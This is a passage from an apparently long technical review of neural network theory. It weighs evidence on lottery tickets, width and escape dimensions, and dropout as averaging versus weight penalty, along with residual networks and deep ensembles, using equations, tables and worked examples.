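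The first two claims look doubtful because training a ticket as part of the full network can move its output in the opposite direction from training it alone. Suppose a ticket outputs 0.6 on an example whose target is 1. If the ticket is trained alone, gradient descent raises its output toward 1. But if the rest of the network adds 0.9, the total is 1.5, so gradient descent lowers the ticket's output.

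To see whether this matters in practice, Martinelli and colleagues generated data from a network with four hidden neurons and trained 100 other four-neuron networks to imitate it. Seven reached almost zero loss, and their starting weights served as winning tickets. The researchers then placed each ticket in a network with a fifth neuron and trained that network 30 times, each time with different random starting weights for the fifth neuron. About 65% of these runs succeeded, but all of them would have if a winning ticket were sufficient. Training often failed to find a perfect solution even though one was always available, since the fifth neuron only had to stop contributing to the output.

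The ticket probably still helped. A success rate of 65% is far above the 7% for four-neuron networks with random starts, although the fifth neuron may account for some of the difference.

A second experiment used tickets from a network with six convolutional layers, trained on CIFAR-10. Martinelli and colleagues restored some of the deleted connections and chose their starting values to do as much harm as possible, so that the ticket's first gradient pointed away from the gradient it would have had alone. They then trained as usual. The tickets ended up less accurate at every level of pruning except the heaviest, where the restored connections may have added enough capacity to make up for the disruption.

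The best evidence for the selection view comes from a control in the same paper's appendix. When the restored connections had ordinary random values, the tickets did as well as before or slightly better. Martinelli and colleagues reply that one counterexample refutes the claim that a ticket is sufficient. They are right if the claim is meant to hold in every case. But real training starts from random weights, so the control is the better guide to whether a ticket usually still works when the other connections are restored, and in this network it did. The control doesn't show that the full network succeeds because of the ticket, since the restored connections could also learn.

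The claim about numbers has less support. Suppose a four-neuron network fails 90% of the time. A seven-neuron network contains 35 different groups of four neurons. If each group were an independent attempt and one success were enough, the whole network would fail with probability $0.9^{35}$, or 2.5%. Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,000 networks at each width from four to seven neurons. The failure rate fell far more slowly than this rule predicts, because the groups share neurons.

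They also tried two more conservative rules for predicting the failure rate. One counts only groups with no neurons in common, and predicts a rate of about 83% at width seven in the example. The other treats each neuron as an independent draw with some chance of learning a needed feature, and predicts 37%. The measured rates fell between the two rules' predictions. Luck in the starting weights may still matter, but the benefit of width looks more like what a few extra neurons would give than what vastly more subnetworks would give.

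### More width, more ways out

Martinelli and colleagues offer a different explanation for why wide networks are easier to train, based on the loss landscape, which is the loss as a surface over all possible weight settings. In a narrow network, gradient descent often gets stuck at a poor local minimum, where every small change to the weights raises the loss. Adding neurons can turn such a minimum into a saddle point, where moving in at least one new direction lowers the loss. They call these new directions escape dimensions.

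The mathematics goes back to a theorem that Fukumizu and Amari proved in 2000. If a network is at a local minimum, duplicating one hidden neuron and dividing its output weight between the two copies gives a wider network that computes the same function and still has zero gradient. But the weights of the two copies can now change independently.

A small example shows why this can help. One unit outputs $v e^{ax}$, and the targets are 1, 0 and 1 for the inputs −1, 0 and 1. The unit's lowest total squared error is 0.67, which it reaches with $a = 0$ and a constant output of 2/3. Changing $a$ to 0.5 or −0.5 tilts the curve and raises the error to 0.81. If the unit is split into two copies with output weights of 1/3 each, moving their input weights apart to 0.5 and −0.5 lowers the error to 0.57, and moving them to 1 and −1 lowers it to 0.45. The two tilts cancel, leaving a curve that rises at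 both ends, as the targets do.

The improvement in this example comes from how the two copies move together. Neither copy fits the data alone, and neither was a better candidate than the other. If much of the benefit of width arises this way, asking which subnetwork won will not explain it.

Martinelli and colleagues trained a three-neuron network on data generated by a four-neuron network. Training got stuck at a mean squared error of about 0.0001. They went back to the starting weights, split one neuron in two and trained again. The wider network followed nearly the same path and slowed down at about the same loss. Then the two copies separated, and all four neurons reached the weights of the network that had generated the data. Escaping a poor minimum does not always lead to a perfect solution. When they widened a different network from four neurons to five, it escaped one poor minimum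 but ended in another with a lower loss.

In networks with one hidden layer, widening the layer may make training more likely to end at a perfect solution. By Martinelli and colleagues' count, families of perfect solutions outnumber the families of saddle points inherited from narrower networks once the layer is about 1.5 times as wide as the task requires. They acknowledge that these counts don't give the probability that gradient descent reaches a perfect solution, which also depends on the size of the region that leads to each one.

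On this account, a winning ticket is an initialization that happens to lie in one of the few regions from which a narrow network can reach a good solution. A wide network doesn't depend on such luck because it can use its extra dimensions to find a solution. Pruning then removes the dimensions that were needed only for training.

The theorem allows exceptions, including a simple one with rectified linear units. Suppose a single unit is being trained to compute $|x|$ on the inputs 1 and −1, and its input and output weights are both 1. It is correct for 1 but outputs 0 for −1. Splitting it does not help, because both copies still output 0 for −1 after any small change. Adding a separate neuron that starts with a negative input weight does solve the problem. Width helps here because some neuron is likely to start with an input weight of the right sign, which is close to the lottery idea, except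 that the ticket is a single neuron.

### A race between neurons

In *It's not a lottery, it's a race*, Hannah Pinson works out how much a good starting direction is worth. She studies networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units that sort inputs into two classes. Each neuron has a target direction, which depends on the examples it responds to. Each example counts in proportion to the network's remaining error on it, with a sign that depends on its class. Let $\delta$ be the angle between a neuron's incoming weights and its target direction, and let $a$ be the neuron's size, the length of its incoming weight vector times that of its outgoing one. Once the outgoing weights have lined up with one of the two classes,

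$$\frac{da}{dt} = \lambda\, \|\gamma\| \cos(\delta)\, a$$

where $\lambda$ is the learning rate and $\|\gamma\|$ is the length of the target vector. Early in training, $\|\gamma\|$ is nearly constant, so a neuron grows exponentially, at a rate that depends on how well it is aligned. Later the error falls, $\|\gamma\|$ shrinks with it, and growth slows for every neuron that shares the target.

Suppose two neurons start at size 0.01, and their cosines with the same target stay fixed at 0.9 and 0.6. When the first neuron reaches size 1, the second is only at 0.22. If both start at 0.0001, the second is only at 0.05. By then the first neuron has removed most of the error, leaving the second little to learn from. Without the first neuron, the error would have stayed high and the second would have kept growing, so its size in the trained network is a poor guide to what it could have learned alone.

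Pinson tested the theory by training a network with 250 hidden neurons on 200 grey images, with aeroplanes and cats in one class and cars and birds in the other. With very small starting weights, the initial angles largely predicted which neurons became largest. Angles measured later, just before the loss began to fall, predicted it very well. The relation was weaker but still clear with starting weights of a more usual size, and also with 2,000 images.

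This account agrees with much of the selection view. The random start largely determines which neurons become important, and pruning by size then keeps them. It also gives a reason why researchers can often identify tickets early in training. But the competitors are single neurons rather than independent candidates. None of them could do the whole task alone, and each one's growth depends on what the others have already learned.

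The theory itself also gives reasons why the prediction is imperfect. Different groups of neurons learn at different speeds, so pruning too early can delete a slow group that the network will need. Target directions may shift as the error falls, which can let a neuron that started badly placed catch up. Martinelli and colleagues add that the derivation requires nearly vanishing starting weights and a fixed set of examples to which each neuron responds, conditions that make it easier to analyse neurons separately. The results therefore support the idea of a race in small networks with one hidden layer, but may not carry over to deep ones.

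### What a winning ticket preserves

If any of several neurons could fill the same role, a ticket may preserve the role without preserving the neuron that fills it. Bebchuk and Shavit had seen clauses move to different neurons during retraining. They define a ticket as a set of neuron-clause pairs for which the starting pattern is already close to a useful one. A mask is one way to produce such a set, and several masks can produce the same set.

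They tested how much the positions of the weights matter by comparing networks with the same number of first-layer weights in different arrangements. For example, a layer with half its weights deleted has as many weights as a full layer half as wide. The last column gives the share of the full 32-neuron network's clause patterns that each sparse network recovered in the same neurons.

| First layer | Weights | Accuracy | Patterns recovered |
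|---|---|---|---|
| 16 neurons, all weights | 256 | 0.707 | – |
| 32 neurons, random half | 256 | 0.736 | 20% |
| 32 neurons, ticket from the start | 256 | 0.767 | 53% |
| 32 neurons, ticket rewound to epoch 10 | 256 | 0.769 | 54% |
| 32 neurons, all weights | 512 | 0.771 | – |

About half of the ticket's advantage over the narrow layer came from spreading the weights over more neurons, which a random mask does equally well. The rest came from the choice of weights. Before retraining, 37% of patterns overall were nearly correct under both the random mask and the ticket from the start. But among the positions that held finished patterns after training, 69% were nearly correct at the start under the ticket, compared with 55% under the random mask.

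These results support the claim that the starting weights give training something to build on, but the mask creates part of that starting point. Each entry in a pattern is a sum over many weights. If two weights contribute 0.5 and −0.8, the entry is −0.3. Deleting the second weight changes the entry to 0.5, which reverses its sign. The state a ticket starts training from therefore never existed inside the full network. Bebchuk and Shavit conclude that a ticket is not "a finished sparse circuit already sitting in the initial weights".

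The choice of ticket also mattered less as the networks grew. With 128 to 256 hidden neurons, several rules for choosing the mask all gave nearly perfect accuracy. A wide network of this kind seems to have many workable sets of positions.

### Many random subsets of a language model

Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, found something similar in pretrained language models. They used reinforcement learning to train three models from the open Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 or 1.5 billion weights, on tasks whose answers a program can check. Before training, they chose 1% of the weights at random and let only those change.

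Nearly all of 20 random choices of this kind did as well as training every weight, or better, on mathematics problems and on a task of sorting names. Any two of the choices had only about 1% of their weights in common, as expected by chance. Training 0.05% of the weights still gave similar results, sometimes slightly worse. Performance dropped sharply at 0.01% and collapsed below that. If reinforcement learning depended on one privileged set of weights, most of the random choices should have missed it.

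Adewuyi and colleagues attribute the result to the small number of directions in which this training changes a model. For one of the smaller models, they estimate that the gradients have an effective rank of about 44, out of 490 million possible directions. If each direction consists of small changes to a great many weights, almost any large random subset of weights can produce the necessary change. Suppose a model's behaviour depends on 1,000 weights only through their sum, which has to rise by 1. Raising every weight by 0.001 achieves this, and so does raising any ten by 0.1. The learning rates in the experiment fit this explanation, as they were 100 times higher than in full training when 1% of the weights could change, and 1,000 times higher when 0.1% could.

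These subsets are not tickets in the original sense, because the other 99% of the weights stayed at their pretrained values and kept contributing to every answer. A supporter of selection could say that pretraining had already picked out the important parts and that reinforcement learning only adjusted them. The experiment began after pretraining, so it can't exclude this. Adewuyi and colleagues also cite earlier work on image classifiers in which random masks did worse than tickets found by pruning. Their own runs lasted only 100 to 150 steps, and training collapsed more often with random masks than without them.

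The result is also weaker evidence of many different solutions than the name "multiple ticket" suggests. If a few dozen directions account for nearly all the change in behaviour, two masks that share almost no weights can lead to nearly the same model.

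## Does a network's output match the average of its subnetworks?

If a dropout network is an approximate average, running it once should give nearly the same answer as running all its subnetworks and combining their predictions. There would be no reason to expect this match if the network were just one function. Researchers have compared the single run with the combined predictions, using every subnetwork in small networks and a random sample of subnetworks in larger ones.

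### Exact averages over a million masks

Warde-Farley and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of ten rectified linear units, small enough to run all $2^{20}$ masks on every test example. They tested seven tasks, each with two possible answers. Four involved telling two handwritten digits apart, two involved telling types of forest apart, and one involved deciding whether a point lay inside a diamond. For each task, they trained 50 networks with dropout under different training settings and compared the error rates of weight scaling and the exact geometric mean.

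"An Empirical Analysis of Dropout in Piecewise Linear Networks" compared the error rate of the weight-scaled network with that of the exact geometric mean of its subnetworks' predictions, and found no significant difference on any of seven tasks. Theory doesn't guarantee this result, because weight scaling is only an approximation when masks are applied to two nonlinear layers. The paper also computed the exact arithmetic mean, whose error rate was always within 0.75 percentage points of the geometric mean's.

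However, an error rate depends only on which answer gets more than half the probability. For the logistic unit with weights of 20 and −10, weight scaling gives 0.993 and the arithmetic mean gives 0.625, but both lead to the same answer. Two methods can also have the same error rate while making mistakes on different examples. The experiment therefore shows that weight scaling is about as accurate as the average, but not that their outputs match.

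### Where weight scaling and the average differ

Rota Bulò, Porzi and Kontschieder (2016), in *Dropout Distillation*, compared weight scaling with the arithmetic mean of the outputs under 100 random masks in larger image classifiers. They also trained a second network of the same design to imitate the average. At each step, they moved its output towards that of the first network under one random mask. If two masks give an answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the single prediction with the lowest average loss against both is 0.7, their arithmetic mean. Imitating one mask at a time therefore moves the second network towards the average without anyone computing it.

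The table gives test errors in percent. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Network and data | Weight scaling | Mean of 100 masks | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, one dropout layer, MNIST | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| LeNet, dropout throughout, MNIST | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Quick, CIFAR-10 | 18.15 | 16.78 | 17.20 |
| All-convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 11.20 | 10.60 | 10.80 |
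| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 11.16 | 11.04 | 11.14 |
| All-convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 32.46 | 30.99 | 32.07 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-100 | 35.28 | 35.05 | 35.20 |

Weight scaling matched the average when dropout applied to a single layer near the output, where the algebra is exact for the geometric mean. The largest gaps, of up to 1.5 percentage points, occurred in networks with several dropout layers. But Network in Network also has several, and its gaps were small, so the number of layers can't fully explain the gaps. In the Quick network, the distilled copy closed about two-thirds of the gap. A single run can therefore come closer to the average than weight scaling does, but it needs different weights from those produced by dropout training.

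Weight scaling can also fail badly. In *An equivariant Bayesian convolutional network predicts recombination hotspots*, a network predicts where in the genome chromosomes often exchange DNA. Averaging over masks gave 64.5% accuracy, while weight scaling gave only 58.2%. Training without dropout gave 63.5%, so someone who tried only weight scaling would have concluded that dropout was harmful.

In other cases the full network does better than the average it is supposed to approximate. Melis and colleagues measured the loss on held-out MNIST digits, which depends on the predicted probabilities and not just the chosen label. The loss was 0.070 for the full network with weight scaling, 0.088 for the geometric mean and 0.100 for the arithmetic mean. On text, the arithmetic mean did better, but mainly because it spreads probability more evenly, which helps on rare words. Dividing the full network's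 logits by a well-chosen constant has a similar effect. On the Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text, this lowered the full network's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 60.9 to 57.5, while the best arithmetic mean reached 57.1.

Melis and colleagues call it misleading to treat weight scaling as an approximation to averaging. They prove that the dropout objective is a lower bound on the objectives of a family of models that share their weights but combine the masks differently. The family includes the arithmetic and geometric means. As they reduced the drop rate at evaluation, the trained network fitted its training text steadily better, and its loss fell from 2.878 at the full rate to 2.731 with no dropout. On this account, dropout mainly trains the full network, and the averages fit less well. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on how much weight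 scaling distorts the predictions, which varies between networks.

### Separate networks with fixed masks

A close match in accuracy would not by itself show that dropout works because of averaging. To test whether it does, Warde-Farley and colleagues built the ensemble that dropout is supposed to imitate, but without shared weights. They trained 360 networks on all ten MNIST digits, giving each network its own fixed random mask and its own random sample of the training examples, and combined the predictions by the geometric mean.

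The ensemble of 360 networks had a test error of 1.66%, compared with 1.06% for one dropout network of the same size before masking. If dropout helped only by averaging differently masked networks, the ensemble should have done about as well. Sharing weights apparently improves the subnetworks themselves.

Warde-Farley and colleagues point out that the comparison favours dropout in two ways. They chose the training settings for the dropout network and reused them for the ensemble, and the ensemble's 360 members are far fewer than the subnetworks in a dropout network. Still, the result fits an older suspicion that dropout works mainly by restricting the weights.

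### Dropout as a penalty on the weights

Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, describe dropout without mentioning an ensemble at all. In their account, random masks add a penalty to the ordinary loss, much as weight decay does. Linear regression shows this exactly. Suppose example $i$ has inputs $x_{ij}$ and target $y_i$, and dropout keeps each input with probability $p$ and multiplies the kept ones by $1/p$. The prediction under a mask $m$ is

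$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_j \frac{m_j}{p}\, w_j x_{ij}$$

Each factor $m_j/p$ has a mean of 1, so the average prediction is the ordinary one, $\sum_j w_j x_{ij}$. The variance of $m_j$ is $p(1-p)$, and dividing $m_j$ by $p$ divides the variance by $p^2$, which leaves $(1-p)/p$. Since the mask entries are independent, the variances of the terms add up:

$$\text{Var}(\hat{y}_i) = \frac{1-p}{p} \sum_j w_j^2 x_{ij}^2$$

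The expected squared error of any random prediction is the squared error of its mean plus its variance. Summing over the examples gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2\right] = \sum_i \Big(y_i - \sum_j w_j x_{ij}\Big)^2 + \frac{1-p}{p} \sum_j w_j^2 \sum_i x_{ij}^2$$

Dropout therefore has the same effect as adding a penalty on squared weights to ordinary regression, with each weight's penalty proportional to the sum of squares of its input. The factor $(1-p)/p$ is 1 when dropout keeps half the inputs and 0.25 when it keeps 80%. Because the sum of squares grows with the number of examples, the penalty grows as fast as the rest of the loss, which is why the one-weight network's spread didn't narrow with more data.

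For logistic regression, where the model predicts a probability $q_i$ for each example, Wager and colleagues derive an approximate penalty:

$$\frac{1}{2}\, \frac{1-p}{p} \sum_i q_i(1-q_i) \sum_j w_j^2 x_{ij}^2$$

The factor $q_i(1-q_i)$ is 0.25 for a prediction of 0.5 but about 0.01 for a prediction of 0.99. The penalty on a large weight is therefore small if its input is usually zero and the model is confident whenever the input is nonzero. Documents often have features like this, such as a rare word that appears almost only in hostile reviews.

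Wager and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 50 useful inputs, each active in 4% of examples, and 1,000 useless inputs that were always active. Training with dropout gave 73% accuracy on test examples with at least one active useful input, compared with 66% for training with the usual penalty on squared weights.

In linear and logistic regression, the penalty doesn't depend on the correct answers, so it can be estimated from unlabelled examples. Wager and colleagues used this to improve a classifier of film reviews.

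### One loss with two descriptions

The penalty account looks like a rival to the averaging account, but for a single masked layer the two come from the same equation, the one behind Hinton and colleagues' guarantee. Rearranged, it reads

$$-\sum_m \pi_m \log p_m(y) = -\log p_{\text{geo}}(y) + (-\log Z)$$

The left side is the average loss that dropout minimises, and the first term on the right is the full network's ordinary loss under weight scaling, so the remaining term, $-\log Z$, must be the penalty of Wager and colleagues. For the logistic unit with weights of 2 and −1, their approximate formula gives a penalty of 0.147, close to the exact value of 0.138.

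The quantity $-\log Z$ is the ensemble's gain over its average member in the averaging account, and the penalty for predictions that vary with the mask in the penalty account. In linear regression, this penalty equals the variance of the subnetworks' predictions. Minimising the average loss therefore pushes the subnetworks' predictions to be similar as well as accurate.

This also suggests why sharing weights matters. A dropout network's single set of weights has to work under many masks, which rules out many ways of fitting the training data. Each of the 360 separate networks could instead fit its examples with weights that would have been useless under another mask.

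Warde-Farley and colleagues tried to separate the effects of averaging and noise using a method called dropout boosting. It draws the same masks as dropout and updates one subnetwork at a time, but each update is meant to improve the whole ensemble's prediction instead of the subnetwork's. They trained 50 networks this way and matched each with an ordinary network trained under the same settings. Dropout boosting was on average no better than ordinary training, while dropout was consistently better.

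They conclude that noise alone doesn't explain dropout's success, and that the ensemble interpretation is fruitful. The first conclusion is well supported, but the experiment can't separate the effect of averaging from that of the penalty. Training the ensemble as a whole minimises $-\log p_{\text{geo}}(y)$ without the $-\log Z$ term. In the one-layer case, that term is exactly the penalty, so the penalty account also predicts that the benefit should disappear.

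Noise does seem to help when the penalty is present. In *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020) trained language models with several masks per example and averaged the losses before each update. This leaves the objective unchanged but makes the updates less noisy. The models did worse on held-out text as the number of masks rose, though even with 32 masks they overfitted less than models trained without dropout. With four masks, adding artificial noise of the right size to the updates restored the performance of ordinary dropout.

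Wei and colleagues then replaced the masks with a penalty and a form of noise, both calculated from the network's derivatives. These worked about as well as dropout in LSTMs and transformers, so a network can get the benefits of dropout without running a subnetwork. Such a network could still resemble an average, because the penalty approximates the increase in loss caused by disagreement between subnetworks.

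### Deep networks where both descriptions fail

The equivalence depends on the full network's output matching the average of its subnetworks' outputs. Helmbold and Long (2017), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, show what happens when the two differ in networks that use rectified linear units and squared error.

Their simplest example has two inputs, 1 and −1, and two hidden units, with all weights equal to 1. Both hidden units receive a total input of 0, so the full network outputs 0. Dropout keeps each input and each hidden unit with probability 1/2 and doubles the kept values, which gives 16 equally likely masks. One mask drops only the negative input and gives an output of 8. Two masks drop the negative input and one hidden unit, and each gives 4. The other 13 masks give 0. The subnetworks' outputs therefore average 1, so the full network fails the output test.

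The penalty behaves strangely too. If the target is 8, the full network has a squared error of 64, but the subnetworks have an average squared error of 54, so the "penalty" is −10. If the target is 0, the full network is exactly right, and the penalty is +6. Helmbold and Long give the general formula. Let $f$ be the full network's output and $\delta$ the difference between a subnetwork's output and $f$. Then

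$$\text{penalty} = \mathbb{E}[\delta^2] + 2(f - y)\,\mathbb{E}[\delta]$$

The second term depends on the target $y$, and it vanishes if $\mathbb{E}[\delta] = 0$, that is, if the full network's output equals the arithmetic mean of its subnetworks' outputs. For squared error, the penalty is then the variance across masks, which is never negative and doesn't depend on the target. I think this shows that the two accounts aren't rivals. They describe the same procedure, and where one fails, the other usually does too.

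The example also shows that dropout does not always train the full network best. With a target of 8, the subnetworks fit better on average than the full network.

Even when the full network equals the average, dropout's penalty on a deep network can be very different from weight decay's. For example, a network with ten inputs equal to 1, ten units in every hidden layer and all weights equal to 0.2 doubles its values at each layer, so it outputs 8 with three layers of weights and 1,024 with ten. Helmbold and Long's formula gives a dropout penalty of about 21 for the three-layer network and about 1.7 million for the ten-layer one when half the units are dropped. The sum of squared weights, which weight decay penalises, rises only from 8.4 to 36.4. Dropout therefore discourages networks whose outputs are large and sensitive to missing units, even if every weight is small.

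Helmbold and Long also question whether dropout prevents co-adaptation. They consider a task in which the target is 1 when all inputs are 1, and 0 when all inputs are 0. Positive weights can solve it, but the output then varies with the number of inputs that the mask keeps. Negative weights can reduce this variation. With three inputs, for example, the first hidden unit can copy the first input, the second can compute the second input minus the first, and the third can compute the third input minus the other two. When all inputs are 1, exactly one unit is active after rectification, as long as the mask keeps at least one input.

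These units are useful only in combination, yet they make the subnetworks' outputs agree. Helmbold and Long prove that in wide enough networks, the best solution under dropout must use some negative weights. In 1,000 pairs of networks with the same starting weights, the network trained with dropout ended up with more negative weights than the other in 584 cases and fewer in 338. Dropout can therefore encourage one kind of co-adaptation, in which units compensate for each other's absence.

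### Do wide networks average their lottery tickets?

Liu and Tegmark make the strongest claim that networks trained without dropout still form ensembles, in their study of networks that learn $y = x^2$. These networks have one hidden layer, mostly of units that use a smooth version of the rectified linear function.

Liu and Tegmark trained a network with only two hidden units 1,000 times, and in the best results the two units formed a mirrored pair. In one, the input weights were 0.83 and −0.83, while the units' constants and output weights were almost identical. Such a pair gives the same output for $x$ and $-x$, as the target function does. Liu and Tegmark treat each pair as a lottery ticket.

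One experiment tested whether wider networks simply average more lottery tickets by comparing networks of a given width with ensembles of two networks half as wide. The single network was much better than the ensemble at width 2 and slightly better at width 4, but there was almost no difference at widths 20 and 40. This suggests that units in narrow networks work together in ways that averaging can't reproduce, while extra units in wide networks mostly add members to an ensemble.

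But they calculated the ensembles' losses instead of averaging the networks' outputs. If two networks have independent errors and losses $L_1$ and $L_2$, the best weighted average of their outputs has the loss

$$\tilde{L} = \left(\frac{1}{L_1} + \frac{1}{L_2}\right)^{-1}$$

For two equally good networks, the predicted loss is half the loss of either. A match at widths 20 and 40 therefore shows only that doubling the width roughly halves the loss. The ensemble theory was meant to explain this scaling law, but any other mechanism that improves the loss at the same rate would also pass the test.

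The formula also assumes that the errors are independent, but an appendix to the same paper shows that the tickets' errors are not. In trained networks with 10, 30 and 50 hidden units, Liu and Tegmark sorted the units into approximately mirrored pairs. Almost every pair followed $x^2$ closely once its output was rescaled, but the pairs tended to be wrong at the same inputs. Liu and Tegmark estimated that the 5 pairs in the narrowest network amounted to one independent ticket, the 15 in the next to two, and the 25 in the widest to three.

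Averaging helps much less when errors are correlated. If 25 estimates have independent errors of equal size, their mean has 4% of the squared error of one estimate. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9, the mean has about 90%.

A note at the top of the paper now says that "the theory in this paper is questionable" but that the empirical results still stand. Those results are less general than the theory. For some other functions, such as $x^4$, the loss levelled off as the networks got wider. In a network with 1,000 hidden units, about half the pairs were useless.

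The experiment is good evidence that some networks pass the competence test without dropout. It is weaker evidence on the output test, because the output of any network with one hidden layer is a sum over its units plus a constant. No matter how we group the units, the groups' contributions add up to the output, even if no group predicts anything.

### Deleting layers from residual networks

A similar claim about much deeper networks comes from Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. In a residual network, each block adds something to its input instead of replacing it:

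$$y_i = y_{i-1} + f_i(y_{i-1})$$

The signal can go through each block or skip it, so a network of $n$ blocks has $2^n$ paths from input to output. Each path corresponds to a list of zeros and ones that marks which blocks it uses, much like a mask.

Veit and colleagues trained a residual network with 54 blocks on CIFAR-10, without dropout, and then deleted single blocks. Deleting a block did not noticeably change the error, except for the few blocks that reduce the size of the image. In VGG, a network without skip connections, deleting any one layer reduced accuracy to chance. The residual network's error also rose smoothly as they deleted or reordered more blocks. They see this behavior as similar to that of an ensemble, which also gets worse gradually as it loses members, but they say that residual networks are not strict ensembles.

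They also estimated that almost all of the gradient during training came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. When they trained a new network with a random 23 of the 54 blocks in each batch, so that most paths were about this long, its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training. Long paths therefore don't seem to be necessary for training.

None of this shows that the output is an average over paths. For two blocks, the output is

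$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big)$$

If $f_2$ were linear, the last term would split into $f_2(y_0) + f_2(f_1(y_0))$, and the output would be a sum over four separate paths. When $f_2$ is nonlinear, the term doesn't split this way, so the second block's contribution depends on the first block.

A network can also tolerate deletions simply because each block makes only a small change. Suppose each of 54 blocks increases its input by 2%. Together they multiply the input by about 2.9. Deleting one block lowers the result by about 2%, deleting ten lowers it by about 18%, and shuffling them changes nothing. We could expand $1.02^{54}$ into $2^{54}$ paths, but the network is still a single function. *Multi-Residual Networks (2016)* adopts the ensemble reading and supports it by counting paths of each length, but the count would be the same in this example.

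The deletion results also suggest that most of the network's subnetworks would be poor members of an ensemble. When Veit and colleagues deleted ten blocks, the error was around 20%, and when they deleted twenty, performance dropped severely. If we keep each of the 54 blocks with probability 1/2, about 98% of the resulting subnetworks are missing at least twenty blocks. Without rescaling, an equally weighted average of these subnetworks would consist almost entirely of ones that predict badly. Rescaling the remaining blocks, as dropout does, might help.

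## Do subnetworks that share weights differ like separately trained networks?

A network can pass the output test even if its subnetworks all compute nearly the same function, but averaging them then achieves little. To judge how much subnetworks differ, researchers compare them with the members of a deep ensemble, which share no weights.

### Deep ensembles and the value of disagreement

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed a way to measure a network's uncertainty. They start several networks of the same design from different random weights, train each on the whole training set in its own random order, and average the predicted probabilities. They recommend five networks. Bagging, which trains each network on a random sample drawn with replacement, made the results worse, probably because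 a sample the size of the training set contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

Five networks take five times as much compute to train and run as one, and five times as much storage, but the gain from adding networks shrinks quickly. On ImageNet, a single network had an error of 22.2%, two had 20.5%, five had 19.1% and ten had 18.7%, so adding the second network accounted for about half of the total improvement.

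The gain comes from disagreement. If $M$ members predict $f_1, \dots, f_M$, with mean $\bar f$, and the true value is $y$, then

$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (f_m - y)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (f_m - \bar f)^2$$

Suppose two ensemble members predict 3 and 7 and the truth is 4. Their squared errors are 1 and 9, which average 5, but their average prediction, 5, has a squared error of 1. The difference of 4 is the variance of the members' predictions. Gillis and Trappenberg give the corresponding result for the logarithmic loss and the normalised geometric mean, where the gain is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the mean to the members, which equals the $-\log Z$ that dropout training penalises.

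Training a deep ensemble, unlike training with dropout, doesn't push the members to agree, because no member's loss depends on another's predictions. Letting the members get worse can even improve the ensemble. In *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) stopped training when the ensemble stopped improving on validation data, instead of stopping each member at its own best point. The members trained for longer and their average loss generally rose, but the ensemble's loss and error fell.

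### Do deep ensembles approximate a Bayesian average?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues call deep ensembles non-Bayesian, following Minka's distinction between Bayesian averaging and model combination. But Wilson and Izmailov argue that deep ensembles do approximate a Bayesian model average. A large network's posterior has many separate regions of good weights, and weights from the same region tend to give similar functions. A few networks from different regions can therefore represent the posterior's variety better than many samples from one region.

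One difficulty for this reading is that a deep ensemble may not weight regions by their posterior probability. How often training reaches a region depends on the starting weights and the path of gradient descent. Suppose one region holds 90% of the posterior probability and gives an answer a probability of 0.8, while another holds 10% and gives it 0.2. The Bayesian average is 0.74. If half of all random starts lead to each region, the deep ensemble's average instead approaches 0.50 as it gains members.

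A deep ensemble also leaves out the uncertainty within each region. In the earlier network with one weight, gradient descent reaches the mean of the targets from every starting point, so the ensemble's variance is zero, although the Bayesian posterior still has some spread. Gillis and Trappenberg describe a remedy called anchored ensembling, which pulls each member towards its own random draw from the prior. This keeps the members apart where the data only weakly constrain them.

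In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov and colleagues compared deep ensembles with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a much more exact method that samples from the posterior but needs far too much computation for ordinary use. They ran it on hundreds of specialised processors. Deep ensembles predicted well, but their predictive distributions differed from those of the sampled posterior. They were still closer to it than standard variational inference was, which gives Wilson and Izmailov some support. However, the sampled posterior predicted surprisingly badly on data that differed from the training data. A closer approximation to the posterior would therefore not always predict better, so the success of deep ensembles is weak evidence that they are Bayesian.

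Researchers have also tried adding the missing uncertainty within regions. *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) reports that combining separate starts with methods such as dropout approximated the posterior more accurately than plain deep ensembles in several tests. But *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) reports that large enough ensembles of ordinary networks generally do at least as well as ensembles of Bayesian ones on data like the training data. Most of the benefit in that setting seems to come from training several networks separately.

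### Dropout samples compared with separate starts

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, tested whether samples taken around one trained network differ as much as networks from separate starts. Their main measure was the share of $N$ test images on which two networks choose different labels:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x_n; w_1) \neq f(x_n; w_2)\right]$$

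This measure needs a correction because damaging a network makes it disagree more with the original just by adding mistakes. Suppose a network is right on 90% of images in ten classes, and we change its labels at random until it is right on only 80%. The damaged copy disagrees with the original on 11% of images, although it has learned nothing new. A different network with 80% accuracy and unrelated mistakes would disagree on 28%. Fort and colleagues therefore divided $d$ by the sampled network's error rate and plotted the result against accuracy, with these two cases as the limits.

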